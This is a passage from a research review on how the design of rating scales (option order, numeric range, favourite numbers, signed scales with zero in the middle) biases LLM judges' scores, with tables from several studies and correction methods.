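| Favours the first position, 1 to 5 | 4.50 | 1.33 |
| Favours the first position, 5 to 1 | 4.67 | 1.50 |

A judge that favours the last position gives higher scores when the options run from 1 to 5 than when they run from 5 to 1, and a judge that favours the first position does the reverse. On the usual list from 1 to 5, Gemma-3-27B, which favours the last position, should therefore look more lenient than it is, and GPT-OSS-20B, which favours the first, more severe. An option gains little from being in the favoured position if it is clearly wrong for the text, so the scores of middling answers, for which both 1 and 5 are clearly wrong, would hardly change.

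*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) found a similar level shift in language models that answer survey questions as members of particular demographic groups. Reversing the response options changed the average answer by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. The original order gave higher values in every subgroup, which fits a preference for later options. Order may affect survey answers more than judging, because an opinion question has no correct answer in a text. The uniform direction also differs from the results of Xu and colleagues, whose judges were split. Agrawal and Mamidi likewise found that the effects of order varied by model among typed decision models.

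Some prompts ask for several ratings at once, such as a story's coherence, surprise and engagement, and list only the criteria, with one numerical range for all of them. Xu and colleagues found that moving a criterion up or down this list significantly changed its average score in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion. The gap between the positions where a criterion scored highest and lowest averaged 0.21 to 0.53 points on the five-point scale, depending on the judge and dataset. Qwen3.5-9B rated the engagement of stories 0.52 points above its average when that criterion came first and 0.25 points below when it came fourth. This difference of 0.77 points is 0.19 after normalization, far larger than the gap of about 0.01 that Feng and colleagues found between a free number and described options.

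The order of the score options also affects which answer ranks first. For each prompt in MT-Bench, Vicuna Bench and SummEval, Xu and colleagues ranked four candidate texts by their average score over the ten orders, then by their average over ten runs with the standard order. The two rankings had different top candidates on 15% to 41% of prompts. GPT-OSS-20B had both the lowest rate, on MT-Bench, and the highest, on SummEval.

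Position preference cannot explain all of these changes. GPT-OSS-120B, which had almost no position preference on average, still changed its top candidate on 21% to 38% of prompts. Xu and colleagues attribute this to variation on individual texts, which can cancel in the average. Ties probably also contribute. Ten readings of the same list mostly repeat the same whole number, so two candidates often share the top score. Averaging over different orders can separate them by a few tenths.

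### Digits, letters and Roman numerals

Li and colleagues tested the ordinary reversal by having five judges score the same responses with the rubric running from 1 to 5 and from 5 to 1. Their runs with letter grades or Roman numerals kept the ascending order. They report how many scores changed and the average size of the change, ignoring its direction. These figures cannot show which judges became more lenient, but the average size of the change is an upper limit on how far a judge's mean score moved. The next table gives this limit in hundredths of the scale for the 2,780 responses of BiGGen Bench, a collection in which each instruction has its own rubric.

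| Judge | Scores changed by the 5-to-1 list | Largest possible level shift, 5-to-1 list | Same, letter grades | Same, Roman numerals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24% | 7.2 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24% | 7.2 | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 29% | 8.2 | 6.9 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46% | 13.2 | 8.7 | 9.6 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 31% | 8.6 | 6.8 | 5.9 |

The true shifts are probably well below these limits for most judges, since upward and downward changes partly cancel. On FLASK, another of their datasets, Li and colleagues found that the order and identifiers of the options had little effect on the overall distribution of scores for any judge except Qwen3-8B. The limit was higher for Qwen3-32B on MT-Bench, where Roman numerals changed 52% of its scores and the average size of the change over all responses was 0.69 points.

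Li and colleagues report the direction of the changes only for agreement with reference scores from humans or GPT-4.1. The 5-to-1 list improved the correlation in most cases for GPT-4o, Qwen3-32B and Mistral Small. Roman numerals usually improved it for GPT-4o and usually reduced it for DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen judges. Letter grades improved it for DeepSeek-V3 in more than half of cases. The changes were small. GPT-4o's correlations stayed within 0.03 of one another, and Qwen3-8B's changed by a little over 0.05 at most.

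Some of the changed scores would have changed even if the prompt had stayed the same. Li and colleagues set the judges' temperature to 0, which makes a model choose its most probable output, but they did not measure how often repeating a prompt would change the score. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* measured this for seven judges at the same temperature. Depending on the judge and benchmark, 64% to 98% of scores stayed the same when the prompt was repeated.

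When the numbering of the levels was reversed, 82% of GPT-5.4's scores on SummEval matched the originals, compared with 86% in a plain repeat. The reversal therefore accounts for only about 4 percentage points of the disagreement. For GPT-4o mini, the match fell from 90% in a plain repeat to 65% with the numbering reversed. Six of the seven judges were least sensitive to the numbering when they rated whether a summary agreed with its source, and most sensitive when they rated coherence or relevance. This may be because a judge can check facts against the source, while coherence calls for an overall impression. Renumbering can also move the best level from the end of the list to the beginning, so position may account for part of the effect.

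The judges' habit of favouring certain numbers may explain part of the sensitivity to labels. Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, measured this habit by asking five open models for a random integer within the range of the rating scale. A model without favourites would give every integer the same probability. The researchers then corrected the judge's scores by lowering the weight of the numbers it overproduced and raising the weight of the others:

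corrected weight of y = original weight of y + λ [log U(y) − log P(y)].

The weights are the model's raw outputs before it converts them to probabilities. U(y) is the probability of each integer if all are equally likely, P(y) is its probability in the random-number test, and λ sets the strength of the correction. The researchers chose λ using items with human scores. In one version of the test, they placed the rating instructions before the request for a random number, because the integers a model tends to output may depend on the task.

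Averaged over the five judges, this version reduced the mean squared error for the coherence of summaries from 2.15 to 1.02, but raised the rank correlation with human ratings only from 0.34 to 0.38. The correction therefore seems to have changed the level or spread of the scores more than their order. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest error, typically about 2.2 points on a five-point scale, and the correction halved it. For the helpfulness of chatbot responses, however, the average squared error fell only from 1.75 to 1.69. A judge's bias toward certain numbers can produce large errors in absolute scores. But Asato and colleagues found that these biases vary with the model, the task and the range, so they do not make judges lenient or severe in general.

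### Averaging over orderings

An analyst who cannot remove a judge's position preference can spread it over all the scores by having the judge rate each answer several times, with the options in different orders, and averaging the ratings. Xu and colleagues compared ten ratings in balanced orders with ten in the standard order on the two datasets that have human ratings. The average from the balanced orders correlated significantly better with the human ratings in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, and never significantly worse.

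The largest gains in correlation were for judges with a clear position preference. GPT-OSS-20B gained 0.075 on HANNA and 0.083 on SummEval. On HANNA, Gemma-3-27B gained 0.070 and Qwen3.5-27B gained 0.076. GPT-OSS-120B, which had little bias to remove, gained about 0.02 on each dataset. However, Gemma-3-27B gained only 0.027 on SummEval, where its bias was strongest, and Gemma-3-12B gained nothing on HANNA despite a marked preference.

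Averaging the judge's scores over three balanced orders captured 70% of the gain from averaging over ten, and five orders captured 87%. Using the standard order ten times captured only 8%, because the judge mostly gave the same scores each time. Ten random orders did about as well as ten balanced ones, so Xu and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from averaging out variation rather than from exact balance. But ten random orders also put each score in each position about twice, so the comparison cannot separate reduced variation from reduced position bias. Averaging matters, since Li and colleagues found that a single random order tended to make the scores less accurate.

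The standard order may also be a poor baseline. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* compared averaging two readings with normal numbering, two with reversed numbering, and one of each. On RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs with a known better response, the mixed average made Gemma-4-31B 2.8 percentage points more accurate than two normal readings but only 0.2 points more accurate than two reversed ones, so reversed numbering alone gave most of the gain. Mixing did not clearly beat both alternatives in any of the 20 combinations of judge and benchmark. Xu and colleagues repeated only the list from 1 to 5, so some of their gain may also come from including orders that work better than the standard one.

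Correlation with human ratings does not show whether averaging corrects leniency, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the correlation unchanged. The choice of orders matters more for correcting leniency. In the invented example, the judge that favours the last position gives the strong answer 4.67 on the list from 1 to 5 and 4.50 on the list from 5 to 1. The average, 4.58, is still too high because 5 is last in one of the lists and 4 is last in neither. Over the five rotations of the standard list, each score is last exactly once, and the average returns to 4.50.

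## One set of answers scored on thirteen numerical ranges

*Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen ranges and found that normalizing the scores often fails to remove the effect of the range when a judge can write any number within it. The same answers scored up to 10 points out of 100 lower on average when the range had unusual ends, such as 0.74 and 1.48. In the most extreme cases, the judge kept writing the same number, just below the stated maximum.

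GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, wrote the answers and judged them. The main comparison covers 2,284 answers from six benchmarks: MATH-500 and AIME (mathematics), GPQA Main (expert-level science questions), LiveCodeBench (programming), Arena-Hard (difficult open-ended requests) and IFEval (requests with explicit constraints). As judge, the model had to give each answer a single number between the minimum and the maximum, based on correctness, completeness and quality. The prompt included a reference answer where one existed, but no explanation of what any number meant. Only the minimum and maximum changed from one range to the next.

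The table shows average scores normalized to a 0–100 scale. The last two columns combine all six benchmarks and compare each range with 0–5, which Kim and colleagues used as their baseline.

| Range | MATH-500 | Arena-Hard | Average change from 0–5 | Scores that moved by more than 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 86.5 | 97.4 | | |
| 0–1 | 85.7 | 94.9 | −2.4 | 15.6% |
| 0–10 | 86.8 | 93.3 | −1.4 | 9.6% |
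| 0–50 | 87.2 | 94.8 | −0.3 | 10.0% |
| 0–100 | 87.8 | 93.3 | −0.6 | 10.7% |
| 0–1000 | 87.4 | 93.9 | −1.6 | 10.2% |
| 3–15 | 85.8 | 94.3 | −1.8 | 15.7% |
| 0.3–0.7 | 85.2 | 88.3 | −4.8 | 19.4% |
| 0.74–1.48 | 85.4 | 89.9 | −4.7 | 24.0% |
| Four ranges with negative numbers | 87.2 to 89.1 | 94.5 to 98.0 | −0.8 to +0.1 | 11.3% to 16.1% |

Most ranges made the judge look stricter than the 0–5 range did, but the direction of the change depended on the task. The 0–100 range raised the average score on MATH-500 by 1.3 points and lowered it on Arena-Hard by 4.1 points. Arena-Hard scores had little room to rise because they already averaged 97.4 with the 0–5 range.

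The drop on Arena-Hard is not just a ceiling effect, because low scores fell too. Kim and colleagues had GPT-5-mini judge eight systems on six of the ranges. Answers from Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest system, averaged 42.3 on 0–5 and 30.0 on 0.74–1.48. GPT-5-mini's own answers fell by 7.2 points on 0.74–1.48 and 9.3 on 0.3–0.7, close to the 7.5 and 9.1 in the main experiment. The eight systems ranked in the same order on all six ranges.

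Across all twelve comparisons with 0–5, 14.2% of scores moved by more than 10 points and 5.7% by more than 20. Some of these scores would have moved without a change of range, but Kim and colleagues did not repeat the 0–5 prompt, so the number is unknown. When *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* repeated prompts unchanged, GPT-5-mini gave the same score only 64% to 83% of the time, depending on the benchmark. A one-point change on a 0–5 scale equals 20 normalized points. The roughly 10% of scores that moved on each range from 0–10 to 0–1000 may therefore be mostly ordinary inconsistency. Inconsistency is less likely to explain the 24% that moved on 0.74–1.48, and it would not explain why the average fell, because random variation should raise scores about as often as it lowers them.

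### Open-ended and checkable tasks

Kim and colleagues added two more open-ended benchmarks, WildBench and WritingBench, to compare types of task. On average, 19.9% of scores moved by more than 10 points on tasks that call for judgement, against 11.8% on tasks with a checkable answer. Average scores also fell further on the added benchmarks. With the 0.74–1.48 range, they dropped from 85.3 to 76.0 on WildBench and from 89.9 to 79.9 on WritingBench.

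The two groups overlap. Arena-Hard was among the more stable benchmarks, with 9.9% of scores changing, compared with 14.6% on AIME. IFEval was the least stable at 26.0%, although its constraints are explicit. Kim and colleagues count it as a judgement task, and a judge does have to decide how much to deduct when an answer meets some constraints and breaks others. Without IFEval, the judgement tasks would average 17.9%, still well above the checkable ones.

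### Stronger and weaker judges

Seventeen judges scored GPT-5-mini's answers to the GPQA and AIME questions on two ranges, 0–5 and 0.74–1.48. Because these questions have known answers, Kim and colleagues could also measure how well each judge distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. A judge that guesses at random gets 0.5. The table shows seven of the judges.

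| Judge | AUROC | Scores that moved by more than 10 points | Average size of the change | Gap between correct and incorrect answers on 0–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.934 | 12.7% | 3.7 | 75.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.913 | 22.7% | 6.1 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0.907 | 5.3% | 3.7 | 80.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.888 | 94.0% | 41.3 | 23.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.879 | 51.6% | 27.7 | 33.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.841 | 15.7% | 7.9 | 48.9 |
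| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.696 | 99.1% | 56.5 | 11.2 |

Judges that separated correct from incorrect answers more reliably also tended to be more stable, but the link is moderate, with a rank correlation of about 0.5 across all seventeen judges, based on the published figures. The small Qwen3-8B was more stable than GPT-5-mini, while Llama-3.1-70B changed nearly all its scores even though it distinguished correct answers fairly well. For Llama-3.1-8B, changing the range moved scores by an average of 56.5 points, five times the gap between its average scores for correct and incorrect answers.

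Kim and colleagues do not report whether these judges' scores rose or fell, or which raw numbers the judges wrote. Weaker judges may treat 1 as full marks because so many scales end there. On the range 0.74–1.48, a score of 1 normalizes to only 35 out of 100.

### Favourite numbers that miss the maximum

The normalization formula shows why a small miss can be costly. The loss from not giving the maximum, as a share of the scale, is

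1 − z = (max − r) / (max − min).

A score 0.2 below the maximum loses 4 points out of 100 on the 0–5 range, but 20 on a range one unit wide.

Kim and colleagues ran further tests on the same six benchmarks to see where GPT-5-mini's scores fell. On the 0–5 range, the judge gave a 5 in 78.9% of cases. The next table shows its most frequent score on seven other ranges. The last column uses 0–100 as the baseline, so its figures are not comparable with those for 0–5.

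| Range | Most frequent score | Share of all scores | Normalized value | Scores more than 10 points from those on 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6–7 | 7.0 | 77.9% | 100 | 16.0% |
| 6.2–7.2 | 7.0 | 58.5% | 80 | 81.5% |
| 3–4 | 4.0 | 77.0% | 100 | 15.9% |
| 3.7–4.7 | 4.6 | 32.9% | 90 | 59.2% |
| 1.3–2.04 | 2.04 | 53.1% | 100 | 12.1% |
| 3.33–4.07 | 4.07 | 38.9% | 100 | 12.4% |
| 0.74–15.74 | 15.74 | 42.0% | 100 | 9.6% |

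The judge gave 7.0 more often than any other score on both 6–7 and 6.2–7.2. A score of 7.0 normalizes to 100 on the first range and 80 on the second. On 6.2–7.2, 58.5% of the answers received 7.0. If all of them would otherwise have earned full marks, losing 20 points on each lowers the average by 11.7 points. The judge's apparent severity on this range is therefore partly an effect of normalization, and it may not have judged the answers to be any worse.

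Such misses distort the score less when the range is wide. When Kim and colleagues kept the minimum at 0.74 and raised the maximum from 1.48 to 15.74, the share of scores that differed by more than 10 points from those given on the 0–100 range fell from 16.0% to 9.6%.

GPT-5-mini often gave full marks when the maximum was an unusual number such as 2.04 or 4.07, but it tended not to when the maximum was 4.7 or 7.2. The scores it gave most were not always round numbers, since it settled on 4.6 when the maximum was 4.7. Kim and colleagues leave the reason open.

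The shares above a threshold should also be read carefully, because the favourites can fall exactly on it. The paper reports that 57.7% of scores on 6.2–7.2 moved by more than 20 points, but a change from 100 to 80 is exactly 20. The count probably includes such cases because computers store decimals like 6.2 with small rounding errors. The raw scores are stronger evidence of the mismatch than these shares.

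The language of the prompt affects how often the judge gives the maximum score. Kim and colleagues translated the judging instructions but kept the answers in English. The first column below averages four benchmarks.

| Language of the instructions | Full 1.48 given on 0.74–1.48 | Arena-Hard scores more than 10 points from those on 0–5 |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 38.7% | 31.8% |
| English | 33.9% | 28.8% |
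| Korean | 21.9% | 53.8% |
| Chinese | 14.3% | 63.8% |

The two languages in which the judge used the maximum least also had the largest disagreement with 0–5, as the boundary explanation would predict.

### Listing the values or explaining the maximum

If the judge overlooks the top of the range, a clearer prompt should help. Kim and colleagues tried two additions to the prompt. One listed every permitted value, for example 6.2, 6.3 and so on up to 7.2. The other told the judge to give the maximum to a fully correct answer, the minimum to a completely incorrect one, and a value in between to a partly correct one. The table shows the share of scores on 6.2–7.2 that differed from those on 0–5 by more than 10 points.

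| Benchmark | Original prompt | Permitted values listed | Maximum explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.8% | 25.4% | 3.2% |
| AIME | 63.3% | 25.8% | 14.2% |
| GPQA Main | 83.5% | 67.0% | 22.5% |
| LiveCodeBench | 93.7% | 81.1% | 28.6% |
| IFEval | 92.9% | 83.4% | 54.3% |
| Arena-Hard | 97.1% | 93.7% | 71.6% |

On this range, explaining the maximum helped more than listing the values on every benchmark. A list shows the judge that 7.2 is available, but not that an excellent answer deserves it. On Arena-Hard, the judge gave 7.2 to 3.0% of answers when it saw the list and to 24.2% when the prompt explained the maximum. Replacing a free number with a choice among described options adds both a list and descriptions, and testing the two additions separately helps distinguish their effects.

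The explanation worked less well on open-ended tasks, perhaps because "perfect" is a harder standard to meet there. A judge can nearly always find something to improve in an essay, whereas a mathematical answer that matches the reference is correct. The 0–5 baseline did not mention perfection, so part of the remaining disagreement may come from the stricter instruction rather than the numbers. Running 0–5 with the same instruction would show whether it does, but Kim and colleagues report no such run.

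The gain on MATH-500 may also be overstated. With the maximum explained, 95.4% of answers earned full marks. That is hard to square with the average of 86.5 on 0–5 in the main experiment, so the test of the remedies may have used different answers. GPT-5-mini's answers to the same benchmark averaged 97.8 in the comparison of eight systems. The other checkable benchmarks do not have this problem, and the two remedies rank in the same order on them.

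### Favourite numbers in other judges

Other models, like GPT-5-mini, also give a few scores much more often than the rest. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), Llama-3.3-70B rated political texts from 1 to 9 and gave most campaign advertisements either 1 or 8 for negativity. Averaging the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, did little to spread the ratings out, because the model gave nearly all the probability to one score.

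This bunching distorted the distances between texts more than their order. When the prompt contained no examples, Llama-3.3-70B's rank correlation with the human reference was 0.89 and Qwen-2.5-72B's was 0.91, but Llama's typical error was more than twice as large, at 0.29 against 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Licht and colleagues suspect that training makes LLMs favour some numbers. In one large collection of training text, "25 percent" appears about five million times, while "24 percent" and "26 percent" appear about one million times each. That could help explain the preference for multiples of five, which *CBEval* (2024) also found in essay grades from 1 to 100. *The signal is the ceiling* concludes more broadly that bunching comes from asking LLMs for numbers at all, not from a particular model or prompt.

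The training that turns a raw language model into an assistant also seems to matter. *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models* (Sato, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared four small models before and after this training, mainly on rating translation quality. On a 0–9 scale, the trained models' scores clustered around 8 (89 when normalized to 0–100), even for language pairs with very different human ratings. The more concentrated the scores were, the less they tended to agree with human ratings (a correlation of −0.60). The trained models were still usually better judges than the raw ones. The paper also tested 1–5 and 1–100 scales, but no range was best for every model and task.

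In *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Fujinuma (2025) shifted a five-point scale without changing its width. The judges rated the coherence of news summaries on 0–4, 1–5, 2–6 and 3–7. On 2–6, Llama models favoured 4, the midpoint, while smaller Qwen models favoured 2, the lowest score. The same Qwen models also leaned towards 2 on 0–4, where it is the midpoint. If scores are converted to a 0–100 scale, a judge that kept answering 2 would drop from 50 to 0 when the range moved from 0–4 to 2–6. Part of this effect may arise because Fujinuma gave unreadable replies the lowest score on the scale.

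Some judges avoid the top score even on an ordinary range. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* tested GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet on 597 clock drawings from a test for cognitive impairment. The scale ran from 0 to 5 with a description of each level, and the drawings were spread almost evenly over the six levels. All four judges gave too few 0s and 5s and too many 1s and 4s, so they were too generous to the worst drawings and too strict with the best. Showing GPT-5 thirty scored examples did not remove the pattern. Judges therefore don't always use 5 on a 0–5 scale as often as GPT-5-mini did in the thirteen-range experiment, though the answers it scored probably also deserved high marks more often than these drawings did.

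### Correcting for a model's favourites

If a judge's favourite numbers are stable, an analyst can measure the preference and adjust for it. The correction by Asato and colleagues measures it by asking the model for random numbers. In *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, Coronado-Blázquez (2025) found that LLMs clearly prefer some numbers in this task even at very high temperatures, which should make their choices more varied. Suppose a model asked for a random integer from 1 to 5 picks 5 half the time instead of a fifth of the time. At full strength (λ = 1), the correction divides the judge's probability of giving a 5 by 2.5, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1.

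In this test, Llama-3.1-8B and Prometheus-7B, a model trained for judging, tended to give the highest number. Gemma-2-9B tended to give numbers at both ends of the range. Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral-7B often gave a 1, although their tendencies changed on the 1–5 range.

The method fails when the score a judge gives most often is not the number it picks most often when asked for a random one. This is why the method hardly improved the helpfulness ratings, which ran from 0 to 4. Human raters gave 4 most often, but four of the five judges gave 3 to most responses. The judges showed little preference for 3 in the random-number test, so the correction made 3 even more likely.

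An older method, contextual calibration, measures a model's bias toward certain ratings by having it rate an empty input such as "N/A". For ratings of how related two sentences are, it reduced the average squared error from 2.86 to 0.97, while the random-number method with rating instructions reduced it to 1.21. For ratings of how coherent summaries are, the random-number method had the lower error, at 1.02 against 1.40 for contextual calibration.

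Fujinuma corrects for favourites by comparing the judge with a smaller model from the same family, which is likely to share them. This technique, called contrastive decoding, scores each number as

log p(large model) − λ log p(small model).

The method gives a number less weight if the small model also assigns it a high probability. Averaged over the four shifted scales, this raised Qwen2.5-14B's rank correlation with human ratings from 0.39 to 0.44. But the small model has to be weak enough. Replacing the 3B model with a 7B one lowered the correlation on the 1–5 scale from 0.47 to 0.28, because the 7B model also penalized correct scores.

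Neither Asato and colleagues nor Fujinuma tested models with more than 14 billion parameters. Their corrections also need the probability of every permitted score, and commercial services often withhold some of these probabilities. When Licht and colleagues used GPT-4o, the service returned only the twenty most likely outputs, which typically lacked at least one of the nine scores for more than 90% of texts. Explaining the maximum in the prompt doesn't require these probabilities.

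## Scales with zero in the middle

Normalization treats a scale from −5 to +5 as identical to one from 0 to 10, with 0 taking the place of 5. In most surveys of people, however, switching from unsigned scales (without negative numbers) to signed scales (centred on zero) raised the average answer. LLM judges that rate toxicity also give higher scores on signed scales, apparently because they tend to read zero as "none" rather than as the midpoint.

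### How people read negative numbers

In *Rating Scales*, Schwarz, Knauper and colleagues (1991) analysed a survey in which 1,032 German adults rated how successful they had been in life on an eleven-point scale from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful". The numbers ran from 0 to 10 for some people and from −5 to +5 for the others. On the 0 to 10 scale, 34% of people chose a number from 0 to 5, compared with 13% who chose an equivalent number (−5 to 0) on the other scale. When both scales are converted to 0–10, the average rating is 6.4 for the 0 to 10 scale and 7.3 for the −5 to +5 scale.

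Schwarz and colleagues favour the explanation that the numbers change what the lowest label means. "Not at all successful" suggests an absence of success next to a 0, but failure next to a −5. Someone with neither great successes nor great failures therefore belongs near the bottom of the scale that starts at 0 and in the middle of the one that starts at −5. They prefer this to the explanation that people dislike giving themselves a negative score, because the signed scale also raised students' average rating of their parents' success, from 7.0 to 8.1. That effect did not differ significantly from the effect on students' ratings of their own success.

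The same difference appeared when people interpreted someone else's rating. Students read that a man had rated his satisfaction with his health at 1 on a scale from 0 to 10, or at the equivalent −4 on a scale from −5 to +5. They guessed that he had seen a doctor 1.0 times in the past month when the rating was 1, and 2.2 times when it was −4.

Rating other people is closer to an LLM judge's task than rating oneself. In *The Numeric Values of Rating Scales*, Schwarz and Hippler (1994) had 412 Germans rate six politicians. The average was 4.9 on the 0–10 scale and 5.6 on the signed scale after conversion to 0–10. The gap was about the same by post and by telephone. Tourangeau, Couper and Conrad (2007) found a similar upward shift in web surveys when they numbered a seven-point scale from −3 to +3 instead of 1 to 7.

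The most recent of these studies found the opposite. In *Between two minds*, Bottoni and Aizpurua (2025) asked people in Hungary, Portugal and Great Britain to rate the effects of climate change from "extremely negative" to "extremely positive". For the effect on people in the world, 82% answered below the midpoint on the signed scale, compared with 71% on the 0–10 scale. Bottoni and Aizpurua suggest that negative numbers made the harm more salient. Signed numbers may push people more firmly to the side of zero they think is right, which would be above zero for a reasonably successful life and below it for harmful climate change.

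### Sixteen scales, one change at a time

Jo and colleagues tested whether LLM judges are also sensitive to such changes. Five models rated the political leaning of 1,700 sentences from US news articles, the sentiment of 5,000 film reviews and the toxicity of 5,000 online comments. They used eight pairs of endpoints:

| Range | Signed | Unsigned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | −1 to +1 | 1 to 3 |
| 5 points | −2 to +2 | 1 to 5 |
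| 11 points | −5 to +5 | 0 to 10 |
| 21 points | −10 to +10 | 0 to 20 |

Each of the eight pairs of endpoints came in two formats, for a total of sixteen scales. In the continuous format, the judge could give any number within the range. In the ordinal format, it had to give a whole number, and the prompt included verbal labels for the levels, such as "slightly toxic".

A minimal pair is two scales that differ in only one of the three features: sign, range or format. There are 40 such pairs among the sixteen scales. For each pair, Jo and colleagues calculated two measures over the N texts. The first, numerical sensitivity, is the average size of the change in the normalized score z:

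(1/N) Σ |z on scale s − z on scale t|.

The second, semantic sensitivity, is the share of texts that move between the lower, middle and upper thirds of the normalized range.

| Feature changed | Minimal pairs | Average size of the change | Texts that changed category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 8 | 0.085 | 20.3% |
| Range | 24 | 0.098 | 18.2% |
| Format | 8 | 0.098 | 19.2% |

Changing one feature therefore moved scores by about a tenth of the scale and put about one text in five into a different category. Some of this is probably ordinary inconsistency between runs, since three of the models ran at a temperature of 1, which leaves some randomness in their answers. Jo and colleagues report no repeat run with an unchanged scale, which would have measured that inconsistency. Both measures leave out the direction of the change, so they cannot show whether a scale makes a judge more lenient.

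Another complication is that 8 of the 24 range pairs differ in their lowest number as well as their number of points, because the short unsigned scales start at 1 (such as 1–5) and the long ones at 0 (such as 0–10). Jo and colleagues chose these endpoints to give every scale an exact midpoint, but 0–2 and 0–4 would have had one too.

Changing the range moved scores by 0.128 on ordinal scales and 0.068 on continuous ones. Rounding probably accounts for much of the difference. It can also explain most of the effect of format on the shortest scales. If a judge's estimates were spread evenly from 0 to 1, rounding them to three levels would move each by 0.125 on average, and the observed change between formats was 0.146. With 21 levels, rounding would move scores by only about 0.013, while the observed change was 0.078. The verbal labels, which differ between the formats, may explain part of the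 rest of the change.

The share of ratings that changed category depended more on the task than on which feature of the scale was changed. Between 29% and 40% of toxicity ratings changed category, compared with 13% to 15% for political leaning and 8% to 10% for sentiment. The 40% figure for toxicity came from changing the sign.

### Zero as "none"

The judges put 12% to 22% of comments in the top third of the toxicity range on continuous unsigned scales, and 47% to 52% on continuous signed scales. Random inconsistency would not produce such a large shift in one direction.

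Jo and colleagues suggest that the models tended to treat 0, rather than the lowest number, as "not toxic". The normalization formula still places 0 halfway up the scale. The table shows how three invented comments would score under each reading, with normalized scores in brackets.

| Comment | 0 to 10 | −5 to +5, zero as the midpoint | −5 to +5, zero as "none" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0 (0.00) | −5 (0.00) | 0 (0.50) |
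| Rude | 4 (0.40) | −1 (0.40) | +2 (0.70) |
| Vicious | 10 (1.00) | +5 (1.00) | +5 (1.00) |

In general, if the judge considers a comment's toxicity to be t on a scale from 0 to 1 and uses only the upper half of the signed scale, the normalized score is

z = (1 + t) / 2.

The score is too high by (1 − t)/2, which is half the scale for a harmless comment and zero for the most toxic one. Any comment with t above one third, such as the rude one, scores in the top third of the scale.

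Toxicity is vulnerable to this misreading because it ranges from absent to strong, so "none" belongs at the bottom of the scale. On a sentiment scale, a neutral review belongs in the middle. A judge that reads zero as "no sentiment either way" gives that review a 0, which normalizes to the correct 0.50. The same holds for political leaning.

This explanation matches the one that Schwarz and colleagues proposed for people, but the evidence for it in LLM judges comes only from ratings of toxicity. Jo and colleagues point out that this was their only task with a single pole, so they cannot rule out that something else about toxicity caused the difference. Testing another single-pole quality, such as how threatening a text is, would help show whether the single pole was the cause.

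The human labels in the toxicity data cannot show which scale is more accurate. They place 43% of comments in the top third, which is closer to the result from the signed scales. But each label is the share of annotators who called a comment toxic, not a rating of how toxic it was, so a comment that everyone found mildly toxic has a label of 1.

On a scale of helpfulness or quality, a judge that treats zero as "no merit" would also give higher scores, but it would look lenient rather than harsh. Kim and colleagues tried four ranges with negative numbers on GPT-5-mini, and its average scores for answer quality hardly changed. But most of those answers scored near the top, where the two readings of zero give similar results. Weak answers would be a better test.

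### Seven levels with and without negative numbers

The rating experiment by Vaugrante and Hagendorff includes a more direct comparison, because two of its scales, 1 to 7 and −3 to 3, have the same number of levels. The other two scales run from 0 to 1 and from 0 to 100. Ten models, each used with three prompts of different lengths, rated the toxicity of 521 short sentences and the sentiment of 501 others, which gave 30 judge designs for each scale and task. The reference for each sentence was the average rating from 15 people for toxicity or 10 for sentiment, on a scale from 1 to 7. The table gives the average absolute bias in points on that scale.

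| Scale | Sentiment | Toxicity | Toxicity designs with a bias above 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 20% |
| −3 to 3 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 73% |
| 0 to 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 13% |
| 0 to 100 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 20% |

Compared with the 1 to 7 scale, the signed scale did no worse for sentiment but more than doubled the bias for toxicity. The average toxicity bias on the signed scale was also 0.31 when positive and negative values were kept, so they can hardly have cancelled out. Virtually all 30 designs must have rated toxicity too high.

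With the same model and prompt, changing the scale moved the toxicity bias by 0.19 points on average and by up to 0.93, or about 15% of the scale's width. Leaving out the −3 to 3 scale reduced the average change to 0.07 and the largest to 0.29, so the other three scales are nearly interchangeable for this task.

The bias is also too small for the judges to have consistently used only the upper half of the scale. If they had, a sentence that people rated x would have scored (7 − x)/2 points too high, or 1.5 points for a sentence in the middle of the scale. An average bias of 0.31 would then require an average human rating of 6.4. That is implausible, because the sentences ranged from harmless to offensive and Vaugrante and Hagendorff had removed the most toxic ones.

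A partial misreading of the scale fits better. The judges may have given harmless sentences the lowest number but avoided negative numbers for anything slightly toxic. This is conjecture, since the published averages do not separate slightly toxic sentences from harmless ones. If it is correct, treating 0 as the bottom of the scale would overcorrect the scores.

The signed scale affected some models much more than others. The published averages imply a typical bias on this scale of about 0.4 points for Claude Sonnet 5 and gpt-oss-120b, but only about 0.2 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Qwen3.8-27B also had a bias of about 0.2 on this scale, but it was just as biased on the other scales, so the negative numbers were not the cause.

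People rated the sentences only on the scale from 1 to 7. If they had used −3 to 3, their ratings might also have shifted, as ratings did in most of the surveys. The bias of 0.31 therefore does not show that the judges would differ this much from people who used the same scale. Comparing the judges' own scores on the two scales avoids this problem.

### Explaining the numbers or the criteria

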